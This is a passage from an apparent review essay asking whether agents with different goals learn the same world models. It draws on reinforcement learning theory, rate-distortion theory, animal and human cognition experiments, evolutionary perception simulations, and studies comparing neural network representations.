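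Each row counts the data for one goal as 1. Having a list is not guaranteed to reduce the data needed by an agent that only has to be within 1% of the maximum, as in the first row. Ridel and Cohen also cite an older method without the second term, but the data it needs grows with $H^5$ rather than $H^3$. In this example it would need about 100 times the data for one goal, at any accuracy. These are only guarantees, so the methods may need less data in practice.

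The way Ridel and Cohen's agent explores also favours the argument. The agent first works out a policy that visits all the states and actions it can reasonably reach. It then follows this policy for many days and uses what it sees to estimate the transition probabilities. It looks at the reward function only after this, and then plans, treating poorly explored actions with caution. A collector and a cleaner using this method would gather the same kind of data, since their goals play no part until they start planning.

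But an agent that knows its goal in advance can often explore much less. Imagine that the kitchen has ten pots, each either clean or sooty. If an agent treats every combination as a separate state, the pots multiply the number of states by 1,024. An agent preparing for any possible goal would then need about a million times as much data, because the amount it needs grows with the square of the number of states. A collector that knows the pots have no effect on pebbles can ignore the pots and needs no extra data.

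A model can also work for every goal on a list without being accurate. Like a value-equivalent model, it can produce the right averages from the wrong probabilities, so it could still fail for a goal outside the list that depends on a few rare outcomes.

### The cost in memory

Rate-distortion theory is the part of information theory that studies how much an agent can forget while keeping the resulting loss acceptably small. It requires a source $X$ and a *distortion function* $d(x,z)$. The source is whatever the agent would ideally remember, together with the probability of each possibility. The distortion function gives the loss from having the record $z$ when the truth is $x$.

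The amount of information that a record $Z$ carries about $X$ is their *mutual information*, $I(X;Z)$. It measures how much the record reduces uncertainty about $X$, in bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The *rate-distortion function* is the smallest number of bits that keeps the average cost at or below some level $D$:

$$R(D) = \min_{Z\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(X,Z)]\,\le\, D} I(X;Z)$$

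Suppose the sailor, the fisher and the harbourmaster have to remember what the sea was like each day, and the four combinations of weather and fish are again equally likely. To make no mistakes, the sailor needs one bit a day for the weather, the fisher needs a different bit for the fish, and the harbourmaster needs both.

Tolerating some mistakes saves more memory than one might expect. The sailor could write down the weather every second day and guess the rest, using half a bit a day and being wrong 25% of the time. The best code with the same amount of memory is wrong only about 11% of the time, because it encodes long stretches of days together rather than one day at a time.

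In rate-distortion theory, the goal determines the distortion function, which measures how bad each error is. The sailor and the fisher have different goals, so they fill the same amount of memory with different things.

Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, use the theory to design an agent that chooses which model of its world to learn. The agent starts with beliefs about which world it might be in. Before each episode it does the following:

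1. It works out a rule for replacing each possible world with a simplified one. Of all the rules with an acceptable average distortion, it picks the one that keeps the fewest bits.
2. It draws a possible world at random, according to its beliefs, and applies the rule.
3. It finds the best policy for the simplified world, follows it for an episode, and updates its beliefs about the real world.

The distortion is the largest squared difference between the Bellman updates of the original and simplified worlds, across the policies and value functions the agent cares about. If it is zero, the two worlds are value equivalent.

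Arumugam and Van Roy illustrate why simplifying makes sense with an example of $N$ worlds running side by side. Every action affects all of them, and the $n$th world gives a reward of at most $1/n$ per step. A standard agent tries to learn about every world, however small its reward. With 1,000 worlds, an agent that learned about only the first 100 could still earn up to 69% of the maximum reward.

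If the agent has room for only $R$ bits, its expected total loss over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps is at most

$$\sqrt{\Gamma K R} + 2KH\sqrt{\mathcal{D}(R)}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}(R)$ is the smallest average distortion achievable with $R$ bits, and $\Gamma$ limits how much reward the agent gives up for each bit it learns. The first term is the reward lost while learning the simplified model. It grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so it matters less over time. The second is the reward lost because the model is simplified, and this loss may recur in every episode. Using more bits increases the first term and reduces the second.

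Arumugam and Van Roy assume that a suitable $\Gamma$ exists, and leave open how to build such an agent for large problems. So far, their result describes a sensible trade-off more than it shows how real agents behave. They also prove that caring about fewer policies and value functions never increases the number of bits an agent needs. A narrow agent will often need less memory than a broader one.

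### When a more complex world costs nothing extra

Marzen and DeDeo (2015), in *The evolution of lossy compression*, find that whether a creature needs more memory in a more complex world depends on how much error it can tolerate.

A creature that mistakes a tiger for a bush may die, but mistaking a tiger for a lion may do no harm, since it should run from both. Marzen and DeDeo suppose that the environment has $N$ equally likely states and that each possible confusion between them does a random amount of harm. They calculate how many bits the creature needs to keep the average harm below a given level.

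The critical level is the lowest cost that any confusion can have. If the creature can tolerate an average cost above this level, the memory it needs levels off as the world becomes more complex. In one example, costs follow an exponential distribution, so small costs are common and large ones rare. A creature that tolerates 1% of the average cost of random guessing never needs more than 6.6 bits, enough for about 100 categories. If it tolerates only 0.1%, the limit is 10 bits, or about 1,000 categories.

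This happens because the number of harmless confusions grows with the number of states. If 1% of all states are safe to confuse with a given state, a world with 1,000 states contains about ten of them, and a world with a million contains about 10,000. Around 100 categories are enough in either case. Marzen and DeDeo compare this to searching the web. As the web grows, a search returns different pages, but people don't need to type more words to find a page that satisfies them.

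Below the critical level, every confusion does too much harm to ignore, so memory has to grow with the world. If the creature tolerates an average harm half as large as that of the least harmful confusion, it needs at least 5 bits for 1,000 states and at least 10 bits for a million. When the world keeps getting more complex, Marzen and DeDeo expect evolution to keep creatures near the critical level, where they can just about make the finest distinctions that matter to them.

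This gives some support to the premise that modelling everything is feasible. A creature with a fixed amount of memory can cope with an arbitrarily complex world if it can tolerate small errors. But it does so by merging states that are equivalent for its own purposes, and a creature with other purposes would merge different ones. The merging that lets the knowledge fit in memory therefore also makes it depend on goals, in both its coverage and its concepts.

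Their calculation can easily be extended to two goals that share one set of categories. Suppose the goals are unrelated, so that a confusion's harm to one is independent of its harm to the other. If 1% of confusions are harmless for each goal, only about 1 in 10,000 is harmless for both. The limit on the memory needed then rises from 6.6 bits to about 13.3, and each further unrelated goal adds another 6.6.

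A day of exploring can provide evidence about a million goals at once, but an agent needs separate memory for each unrelated goal. It might gather data that would serve almost any goal and then keep only what serves its own.

### Why it can pay to ignore a possibility

*Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung 2020, latest version October 2026) studies an agent that has to forget almost everything it sees. One of $N$ possibilities is true, and which one never changes. In every period the agent guesses which one it is and then sees a noisy signal, but it never finds out whether its guess was right. The agent has $M$ memory states and can learn only by moving from one to another when it sees a signal. It aims to do as well as possible in the long run.

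Suppose pebbles always wash up in the same cove, which is equally likely to be the north, middle or south one. A daily sign points to that cove half the time and to each of the other two a quarter of the time. An agent with unlimited memory would count the signs and eventually be certain.

An agent with three memory states might use one for each cove and always go where the latest sign pointed. It would be right 50% of the time. But it could ignore the south cove and use its three states for "confident of north", "unsure" and "confident of middle". When unsure, it becomes confident of whichever of the two coves a sign supports. When confident, it rarely lets a contrary sign make it unsure. It has to respond to two contrary signs to change its mind completely, which makes it much harder to mislead. This agent can be right almost 80% of the time if the pebbles are in the north or middle cove,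 but it is never right if they are in the south cove. Its average is about 53%, so ignoring a cove is slightly better than considering all three.

The agent would do better to consider all the coves if the signs were clearer, which in this example means more than three times as likely to point to the right cove as to any particular wrong one. The south cove is as important as the others, so the agent ignores it only because memory is scarce. Leung shows that when possibilities differ, an agent will ignore one that is sufficiently unlikely, worth little to guess correctly, or hard to tell from another.

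The ratio of possibilities to memory states matters most. For a fixed set of possibilities, the agent's losses shrink exponentially as memory grows. Leung also describes a way of learning that needs no information about the agent's prior beliefs or what it values and, with enough memory, works almost perfectly for every agent in the model. This supports the argument for goal-independent models, though less than it seems to, because every agent in the model does best by guessing the truth, and each possibility calls for a different guess. So none of them can ignore part of the world the way the sailor can ignore the fish.

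If the number of possibilities grows at least as fast as memory, then under fairly general conditions on the signals, the agent ends up ignoring almost all the possibilities, whatever method it uses. If no small group of possibilities is especially likely, the agent's long-run success rate falls towards zero.

Two such agents can disagree forever, even if both see the same endless series of signals. For example, if there are four coves, and one agent has ignored the first two while the other has ignored the last two, they will never make the same guess. Unlike the collector and the cleaner, these agents have to answer the same question, so they disagree because they cover different coves.

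Leung allows the agents to differ in their prior beliefs, their utilities, the quality of their signals and the size of their memories. The proof that they can disagree permanently uses different prior beliefs, but different utilities can have the same effect when wrong guesses earn nothing. Each possibility then contributes to an agent's long-run payoff in proportion to its probability times the value of guessing it correctly. An agent that thinks the south cove is a hundred times less likely than the north cove faces the same problem as one that thinks the two equally likely but values finding the south cove a hundred times less. So different goals alone can make two agents disagree permanently about a fact, even though both would prefer to be right.

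A difference in memory alone can also lead two agents with the same beliefs, goals and evidence to different conclusions. Leung gives an example with three possibilities, where the first is slightly more likely than the others but the second and third are easier to tell apart. An agent with one memory state can't learn anything, so it always guesses the first. An agent with two memory states does best by ignoring the first and using the signals to choose between the second and third, so the two agents never agree.

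These agents have to commit to a guess every time, because Leung rules out safe options, such as searching a place that is never ideal but always reasonably good. Real agents can often hedge or admit that they don't know, so the model probably overestimates how often a lack of memory leads to outright disagreement.

### Whether more capacity solves the problem

In a world of fixed size, agents with different goals can learn the same things if they have enough capacity. A collector and a cleaner with enough memory could both learn every cove and pot on the island. In Leung's model, two agents who face the same possibilities come to agree almost all the time once both have enough memory, even if their goals and evidence differ. Lewandowski and colleagues point out that typical reinforcement learning environments are also finite, so a learner that keeps growing can eventually outgrow them.

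Lewandowski and colleagues prove that in a world without limits, a larger agent can achieve more interactivity, but every agent's interactivity is still limited. In their experiments, neural networks observed only their own actions. Networks with only linear layers did better as they became wider and especially as they became deeper. Nonlinear networks, the usual kind, did not sustain their performance. So extra capacity is useful only if the agent's way of learning can exploit it.

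In Leung's model, memory has to grow faster than the number of possibilities. If the possibilities increase from a thousand to a million, an agent with a thousand times as much memory is no better off than before.

The answer depends on how much of the world a goal involves. The tides and the pots don't become more complicated when an agent gets a bigger memory, so agents whose memories keep growing could eventually share complete models of them. Other agents are harder to model completely because their memories can grow too. If the collector and the cleaner both double their memories, each has twice as much room for a model of the other, but that model also has to hold twice as much.

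## What people and animals learn beyond their present goals

Rats and people have limited memories, and their goals change from one hour to the next. Experimenters can therefore compare what rats or people learned about a place with what they needed to know for their goal at the time. Rats sometimes learn more than they needed, while people can miss things in plain sight that don't matter for what they are doing.

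### Rats in a maze without food

In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze of T-junctions. *Tell me why*, a paper on memory, describes the results. Rats that found food at the end every day got steadily faster at reaching it. Rats that never found food improved very little. The third group found no food until day 11, but then caught up with the always-fed rats and surpassed them.

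Tolman concluded that the late-fed rats had been learning the maze all along but had no reason to show it until they were fed. If rats learned a route only by getting food for it, the late-fed rats should have needed about as long to improve as the always-fed rats had. He called this learning without reward *latent learning*. Ormrod (2008) explains that, in Tolman's view, animals can learn without a reward, but a reward makes them more likely to use what they have learned.

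By the early 1950s, psychologists had published dozens of studies on whether animals can learn without reinforcement, but had not settled the question. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and lists several errors that persist in them, including the claims that the experiments prove beyond doubt that animals can learn this way and that only a map in the rat's head could explain the results. *Tell me why* notes that even a rat that never found food got a small reward at the end, because it got out of the maze.

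The rats also had goals, even when they were learning without food. They were hungry, and a hungry animal in a strange place has a good reason to find out where things are. Curiosity is a drive too, so an animal that explores just to explore is still getting something it wants. The late-fed rats resemble the newcomer to the island who keeps notes on everything until it becomes clear what the coins are for.

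All the rats also wanted the same thing, so the experiment doesn't compare learners with different goals. A stricter test would let thirsty rats walk past food on their way to water and then check, once they were hungry, whether they knew where the food was.

How an animal explores also affects what it learns. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) discusses an older experiment by Karn and Munn with five groups of rats. Some had no experience of the maze before the rewards began, and some had only got used to being confined. Another group had explored the maze for five days, with each trial ending at the empty spot where the reward would later be. These differences significantly affected how the rats learned once there was a reward.

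A *successor representation* is one way to account for this. It records, for each place, which other places the animal tends to visit soon afterwards. This record is useful for planning, but it depends on the animal's habits. If rats learn this way, two rats with different goals could take different routes through the same maze and learn different things about it.

It is also unclear how freely rats can reuse what they know. In 1946, Tolman and his colleagues trained 56 female rats to cross a platform and follow a runway with several right-angled turns to a reward. They then blocked the familiar path to see whether the rats would take a new one that led more directly to the goal. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 12 studies with 46 experiments, finds that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence for shortcuts. The rats in the original experiment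 could also have chosen the right path by heading for the light, because the only lamp in the room was behind the reward.

Latent learning therefore supports a fairly modest form of reusability. A rat can learn something before there is a reward for it and use that knowledge once there is one, but that doesn't mean the rat has a map it could use to plan any route.

### What people leave out of a plan

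In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) gave participants on-screen mazes that they could see in full. Participants moved a blue dot to a goal, around walls and blue obstacles. The start, goal and obstacles changed on every trial.

The researchers' model assumes that a person plans with a simplified version of the maze, called a *construal*, that includes only some of the obstacles. The person finds a good route through this simplified maze and then has to follow it in the real one. The value of a construal $c$ is

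$$\mathrm{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

where $\pi_c$ is the resulting plan, $U(\pi_c)$ is how well the plan works in the real maze, and $|c|$ is the number of obstacles in the construal. Each step on the way to the goal costs 1. If leaving out an obstacle would waste four steps, including it is worth 4 and costs 1, so it belongs in the construal. If the obstacle makes no difference to the route, leaving it out saves 1.

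In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes with seven obstacles apiece. After every maze they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. People were generally more aware of the obstacles that, according to the model, they should include.

This could have happened because useful obstacles tend to be close to the route. The researchers therefore designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but important for choosing it, for example because they blocked a better one. In one version, 78 participants saw two obstacles after each maze and chose which one had been there. The model predicted both how often they were right and how confident they were.

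To test whether people just remember whatever is eye-catching or whatever they pass, the researchers ran two comparisons. They showed 88 other people the same patterns for the same length of time but gave them a task with no planning, and they had a further 80 people follow a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's route. Even after allowing for what these people remembered, the model helped explain what the planners remembered. In another version, the obstacles stayed hidden until participants moved the mouse over them, and people looked more often, and for longer, at the obstacles that the model included.

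This is good evidence that goals affect which parts of a scene people take into account. But the layout changed along with the goal, so the study doesn't quite compare two goals in one world. The mazes were also never repeated, so people had no reason to remember an obstacle that was irrelevant the first time, whereas Tolman's rats returned to the same maze day after day. Ho and colleagues also leave open how people find a good simplification, which is puzzling because people would seem to need to look at an obstacle before they could work out that it is irrelevant.

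Even experts can overlook conspicuous things when their attention is elsewhere, which psychologists call *inattentional blindness*. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes a 2013 study by Trafton Drew and colleagues as the best-known study of it in radiology. They asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of chest scans for lung nodules, and put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set. Twenty of the 24 didn't report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

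None of the 25 people without medical training who did the same task saw the gorilla, so the experts did slightly better. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) found the opposite with professional fingerprint analysts, who were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in one of the prints. Robson and Tangen think this is probably a sign of skill, because the analysts have learned to filter out what doesn't help to match prints.

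Such narrow attention can harm a person's wider goals. A radiologist wants to know about anything that threatens the patient, but according to the review, noticing one abnormality in an image can make them less likely to notice others.

### Maps in the brain that follow rewards

Goals also affect how neurons represent a place. *Place cells*, in the brain's hippocampus, fire when an animal is in a particular spot. *Grid cells*, in a neighbouring region, fire at many spots that form a regular pattern across the floor. Many neuroscientists regard these cells as part of an internal map.

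When an animal forages in an open space without a definite goal, the spots where its place cells fire usually cover the whole area evenly. The review *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* describes several changes that can occur once there is a goal, such as firing spots moving towards it or new ones appearing there. *New Approaches to 3D Vision* reports an experiment by Boccara and colleagues in which rewards distorted the regular firing pattern of grid cells, and many firing spots moved towards the goals.

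*A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward* reports recordings from 11 mice on a track. The researchers moved the reward but kept the surroundings the same, and compared where each place cell fired before and after. In a typical session they imaged about 950 cells, roughly half of them place cells.

| What the place cells did when the reward moved | Average share of place cells |
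|---|---|
| Kept firing at the same place on the track | 21.4% |
| Changed where they fired, at a distance from the reward | 15.6% |
| Stopped having a clear place | 11.2% |
| Gained a clear place | 6.8% |
| Followed the reward to its new position | 4.8% |

These groups account for about 60% of the place cells. Some cells change between periods even when the reward stays put, but more changed when it moved. Moving the reward therefore altered the map both near the reward and far from it, while about a fifth of the cells continued to mark the same places.

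If more cells fire around a reward, the animal may be able to represent that area in finer detail. That would be a difference in coverage and wouldn't necessarily make its predictions about other areas wrong. But if the brain uses grid cells to measure distance, a distorted grid might also produce wrong distances, and animals with different goals could then disagree about how far apart places are. The recordings alone don't show which happens.

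Rewards also change how animals move. According to the review on place cells, an animal with a goal runs in different directions, at different speeds and through different places, which makes such recordings hard to interpret. A change of task can also coincide with a change of surroundings. An experiment by Butler and colleagues found a wide reorganization of rats' grid cell maps, but the rats did their memory task in a different environment, so either the task or the environment could have caused it. The later paper *Home, head direction stability, and grid cell distortion* found that rats' grid cells shifted towards a home placed in the environment but that the map as a whole did not reorganize.

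Some distortions are unrelated to goals. If an experimenter stretches an enclosure, the grid stretches about half as much, and the shape of the walls can distort it further. So two rats with different goals could share the same errors because they have the same kind of brain, much as the two MountainCar agents' extracted models were wrong in nearly the same way.

### Perception tuned to payoffs

Natural selection could shape animals' perception around their needs more thoroughly than learning can. In *Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?*, Hoffman, Singh and Mark argue that evolution need not favour accurate perception, although vision researchers often claim that it does. In their simulations, creatures that perceive only what things are worth to them can drive accurate perceivers to extinction. Hoffman, a cognitive scientist, compares perception to a computer desktop, where icons help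 people because they hide how the machine works.

*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a frog that lays its eggs in pools of water. The eggs do best if the water is neither too fresh nor too salty. Pools 1 to 11, numbered in order of saltiness, might be worth 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0 to the frog. The frog sees each pool as either red or green.

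An accurate frog might see pools 1 to 5 as red and the rest as green, so that the colours reflect how salty the water is. It does best by choosing green, which is worth 11 on average. A frog whose perception is tuned to its eggs sees pools 4 to 8 as green and the pools at both extremes as red. It can't tell fresh water from brine, but its green pools are worth 17.6 on average, so it will leave more offspring.

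In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017) prove a general theorem that a "fitness" strategy for acting on ambiguous perceptions does consistently better than a "truth" strategy. The truth strategy is to estimate the most likely state of the world and act on that, while the fitness strategy is to act on the expected payoff. Suppose a striped shape is a bush with probability 0.9 and a tiger with probability 0.1, and that walking past gains 1 if it is a bush and loses 100 if it is a tiger. An animal using the truth strategy takes the shape for a bush and walks past. An animal using the fitness strategy keeps away, because walking past has an expected payoff of −9.1.

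But the truth strategy fails in this example because it ignores uncertainty. A creature with accurate probabilities for bushes and tigers could calculate the same expected payoff and would also keep away. The theorem is therefore a weak argument against world models that include probabilities. Under the theorem, though, a creature could still manage without such a model by learning directly that striped shapes are dangerous.

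*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020) presents a related result that is more of a problem for accurate perception. It shows that payoffs rarely preserve the structure of the world, such as the order of the pools by saltiness. If someone assigned 11 different payoffs to the pools at random, the chance that they would rise or fall steadily from fresh to salty is about 1 in 20 million. Real payoffs aren't random, since similar pools usually have similar effects on eggs. But a smooth payoff often peaks in the middle, and then fresh water and brine look alike to a creature that perceives only payoffs.

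### One pair of eyes for many goals

The frog also has to eat. Suppose only pools 1 to 5 contain fly larvae. The accurate frog finds larvae in every red pool, but the frog tuned to its eggs finds them in only half of its red pools, because the rest are full of brine.

Berke and colleagues ran evolutionary simulations with creatures like these. Each population had 1,000 creatures that saw 11 resources in two colours. They made 100 choices per generation, and those that chose better had more offspring, which inherited their way of seeing with occasional mutations. The researchers varied the number of tasks, each with its own payoffs. The creatures always knew which task they faced and could adapt their choices to it, but they could not change how they saw the resources. After 1,500 generations, the researchers checked whether the most common way of seeing was accurate, meaning that all the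 resources of one colour came before all those of the other.

| Number of tasks | Runs in which accurate perception won |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | more than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

When perception serves only one task, the results largely match those of Hoffman's group. The two sides differ mainly on how many goals a single perceptual system has to serve. In 2012, Hoffman and Manish Singh raised the question of whether serving more goals would make perception more accurate, but saw no reason in principle why it should.

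The variety of tasks matters more than their number. With only two tasks, accurate perception won in 10% of runs when the payoffs were nearly identical, 91% when they overlapped by about half, and all runs when they overlapped by about a tenth. Some of this may be due to the task design. Each task's payoffs rose to a single peak, so two tasks with little overlap tend to have peaks toward opposite ends of the scale, and one dividing line between the peaks then works well for both.

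Accuracy in these simulations is also very coarse. A creature that can tell only "low" from "high" counts as accurate, though it can't distinguish resource 1 from resource 5. But the creatures did converge on the same categories. With 2,000 tasks, 82% of the million creatures in the final generations divided the scale as evenly as possible, into groups of five and six resources. This is some evidence that creatures with many varied goals come to share concepts, but it doesn't show whether two creatures that each have a single, different goal would.

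In *Between Interface and Truth*, Dalla Riva proves a more general version. If perception has to stay the same across tasks, selection favours keeping exactly the distinctions those tasks require, as far as the creature's capacity allows. Suppose pools 1 and 11 are equally common and a frog can't tell them apart. Both are worth 0 for eggs, so confusing them does no harm when the frog is laying. If they are worth 20 and 0 for food, the frog's best estimate for either one is 10, which is always off by 10, giving a squared error of 100. If the frog is looking for food one time in ten, its average squared error for these pools is 10.

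As with value-equivalent models, adding tasks can only increase the number of distinctions the creature needs, but it never needs distinctions that don't affect any of its tasks. Berke and colleagues accept that payoff-tuned perception might describe animals with very few goals, such as dung beetles, and presumably it might also describe ticks.

Meeting a single need can also require knowing more than payoffs. Dalla Riva describes B. L. Anderson's 2015 objection that an animal whose body has too much or too little of something has to know which, because the remedies are opposite. If the frog's body is short of salt and it perceives only that something is wrong, it won't know whether to look for saltier or fresher water.

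*Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024), a paper on bees and bats, similarly concludes that visual perception needs accurate internal models and that shortcuts are not enough.

The reply to Hoffman depends on perception staying fixed when goals change. If a frog could see pools differently when laying eggs and when hungry, each view could be tuned to the payoffs of that goal. Berke and colleagues doubt that human vision is so flexible. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Psychologists disagree about how generally perception stays fixed in this way, so Berke and colleagues present their conclusion as conditional on it.

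### Lasting knowledge and the task in hand

Perception can stay the same across goals even when attention changes. Ho's participants could see the whole maze but planned with only part of it. Drew's radiologists knew what a gorilla looks like and would have immediately spotted the one they missed if someone had asked them to look for it. Missing it shows only which knowledge they were using at that moment. An agent can therefore have a broad, lasting store of knowledge and use only a narrow part of it for the current task.

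The number of goals each has to serve can explain why lasting knowledge is broad while plans are simple. An animal's knowledge has to serve goals it doesn't have yet, whereas a plan serves a single known goal, and the planner can make a new one for the next goal. Evidence that people plan with simplified models is therefore not evidence that their lasting knowledge is equally narrow. Likewise, a rat's broad knowledge of a maze doesn't mean that it considers the whole maze every time it runs to the food.

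The argument for goal-independent world models is more plausible for the knowledge people and animals store than for the plans they make. But most of the evidence about stored knowledge comes from animals with similar needs. Rats that get food on different days all get hungry, and the creatures in each simulated population face the same tasks. None of these experiments compared individuals who had wanted different things all their lives.

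Professional training probably comes closest. Fingerprint analysts spend years looking for the details that distinguish one print from another. Robson and Tangen suggest that the analysts missed the gorilla because of a learned filter that they carry from case to case. If so, long practice at one task can also shape a person's lasting store of knowledge. The analysts still share a great deal of everyday knowledge with the novices, but the two groups have also had the same everyday goals.

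## What trained networks learn under different objectives

Researchers choose a neural network's training objective from the start, so they can train networks on different objectives and compare what they learn. They can't run a similar experiment on people, because they can't control what someone wants throughout life. One network might learn to name the objects in photographs, another to fill in missing parts of photographs, and a third to predict the next word of a text. If all three represent the world in much the same way, that is some evidence that what a learner knows depends less on its purpose than on the world it learns about.

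The evidence is indirect, because most of these networks never act and may have no goals of their own. They also tend to learn from the same collections of pictures and text, which could make them alike whatever their objectives.

### Comparing two networks

At each layer, a network turns its input into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Comparing two networks' lists directly doesn't work because, as *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) explains, the same input gets different numbers each time a network is trained from scratch, even if the underlying structure is the same. Two maps of the same island would differ in a similar way if one had north at the top and the other had east. Researchers therefore compare relations between inputs, such as which pictures a network places close together.

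Suppose two networks each place four pictures along a line:

| Picture | Position in network A | Nearest picture in A | Position in network B | Nearest picture in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pebble | 0 | Shell | 0 | Shell |
| Shell | 1 | Pebble | 10 | Pebble |
| Pan | 6 | Pot | 22 | Shell |
| Pot | 5 | Pan | 40 | Pan |

The networks agree on the nearest neighbour of three pictures out of four, so their *neighbour overlap* is 0.75. More generally, the measure looks at the $k$ nearest neighbours of each of $n$ items. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, define it as the average share of these neighbours that the two networks have in common:

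$$\frac{m_1+m_2+\cdots+m_n}{nk}$$

where $m_i$ is how many of item $i$'s nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. Two unrelated networks would score $k/(n-1)$ on average, which is a third in this example but only about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

Neighbour overlap ignores distances. If network B moved the pot from 40 to 4,000, the score would stay the same. Another common measure, *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), would change because it compares how similar every pair of items is in each network.

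Both measures mainly test for shared concepts, by checking whether two networks treat the same things as alike. They don't show whether the networks' predictions agree, and they cover only the items that someone chose to test. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that correlations of this kind can't settle what a network represents. For example, one network might group pots together while another groups pots with dark round stones. If none of the test pictures contains such a stone, the two networks would look the same, much like Harry's concepts of "H₂O" and "H₂O or XYZ".

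### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and text are the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks increasingly represent the reality that produces them.

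"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision networks and found that those that could do more of a varied set of visual tasks represented images more similarly. It also compared vision networks with language networks, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The better a language network was at predicting text, the more closely the similarities it represented between captions matched those a vision network represented between the pictures. This match is striking because a picture of a boat and the word "boat" have nothing obvious in common as inputs.

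However, the highest overlap between vision and language networks was only about 0.16. With ten neighbours per item, the networks shared fewer than two on average, which is far above chance but leaves most neighbours different. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

Huh and colleagues' main explanation for convergence is that each task rules out some representations, so networks that can do many tasks have fewer ways to differ. The same reasoning applies to value-equivalent models. Huh and colleagues add that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and that networks tend towards simple solutions, which further limits how they can differ.

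They also give a mathematical argument about networks that learn which observations occur close together. Such a network can solve its task by making the similarity of two observations $a$ and $b$ equal, apart from a constant, to

$$\log\frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)}$$

If pebbles appear in 2% of all scenes but 20% of scenes with a beach, the ratio is 10 and its natural logarithm is about 2.3. If every event in the world has exactly one picture and one description, pictures occur together exactly as often as the matching descriptions do. A network that learns from pictures and one that learns from text will therefore learn the same similarities.

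This is a good argument that the type of input need not matter, but a much weaker one that goals need not matter, since both networks have the same objective. Real pictures and descriptions also carry different information. Huh and colleagues varied the length of captions and found that more detailed ones made the language networks more similar to the vision networks.

They limit the hypothesis to systems that have to do well at many tasks. A system that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common. The argument therefore supports convergence between two handymen better than between the collector and the cleaner.

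### How much similarity survives

Bigger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two such reasons. One is width, the number of values in each representation. In a very wide network, unrelated items tend to be about equally far apart, and two such networks can get a high CKA score for that reason alone.

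The other is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks give 2,304, so the deeper pair will usually have a higher best score even if every match is accidental.

To correct for both, the researchers shuffled the items in one network, so that the representation of one picture was paired with the caption of another. They then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they found the threshold that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. They rescaled the original score so that this threshold became 0 and a perfect match stayed at 1. For example, with a threshold of 0.4, an original score of 0.5 becomes $(0.5-0.4)/(1-0.4)$, or about 0.17.

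Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. Before it, CKA scores had a correlation of 0.86 with how good the language network was. Afterwards the correlation fell to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with network size. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which items are close neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things.

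You et al. think this conclusion is too narrow. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them, so the two measures could differ because of their scope or their use of distances. They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, they found the shortest set of links that joins all the items into a tree, then counted the links that two networks shared. This overlap survived the correction and generally grew as networks became more capable. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to match, similarity fell and its growth with capability flattened. They found the same pattern for close neighbours.

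The remaining agreement is about which things go together, both across the whole collection and within small groups. There is much less agreement about how similar things are. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank the possible standards of similarity from weak to strict. They point out that the Platonic hypothesis is a claim of agreement by a very strict standard, but most of the evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, which is near the weak end.

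Shuffling also can't rule out every explanation unrelated to learning about the world. Two untrained networks might both place bright pictures near other bright pictures, and they would still beat the shuffled comparison. Untrained networks are therefore a useful control. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, untrained models were more similar to each other than trained models were. The paper attributes much of the similarity to the models' common design and suggests that training drives them apart as each develops its own way of solving problems. It attributes the similarity that remains to shared design and shared training text.

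They also found that trained models were most alike in the layers that process the input, and on hard problems that the models got wrong. Their results are evidence against treating similarity between language models as a direct sign of a shared understanding of reality. Similarity between vision and language models is harder to explain this way, since nothing in an untrained network links a caption to the picture it describes.

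### Models of molecules and materials

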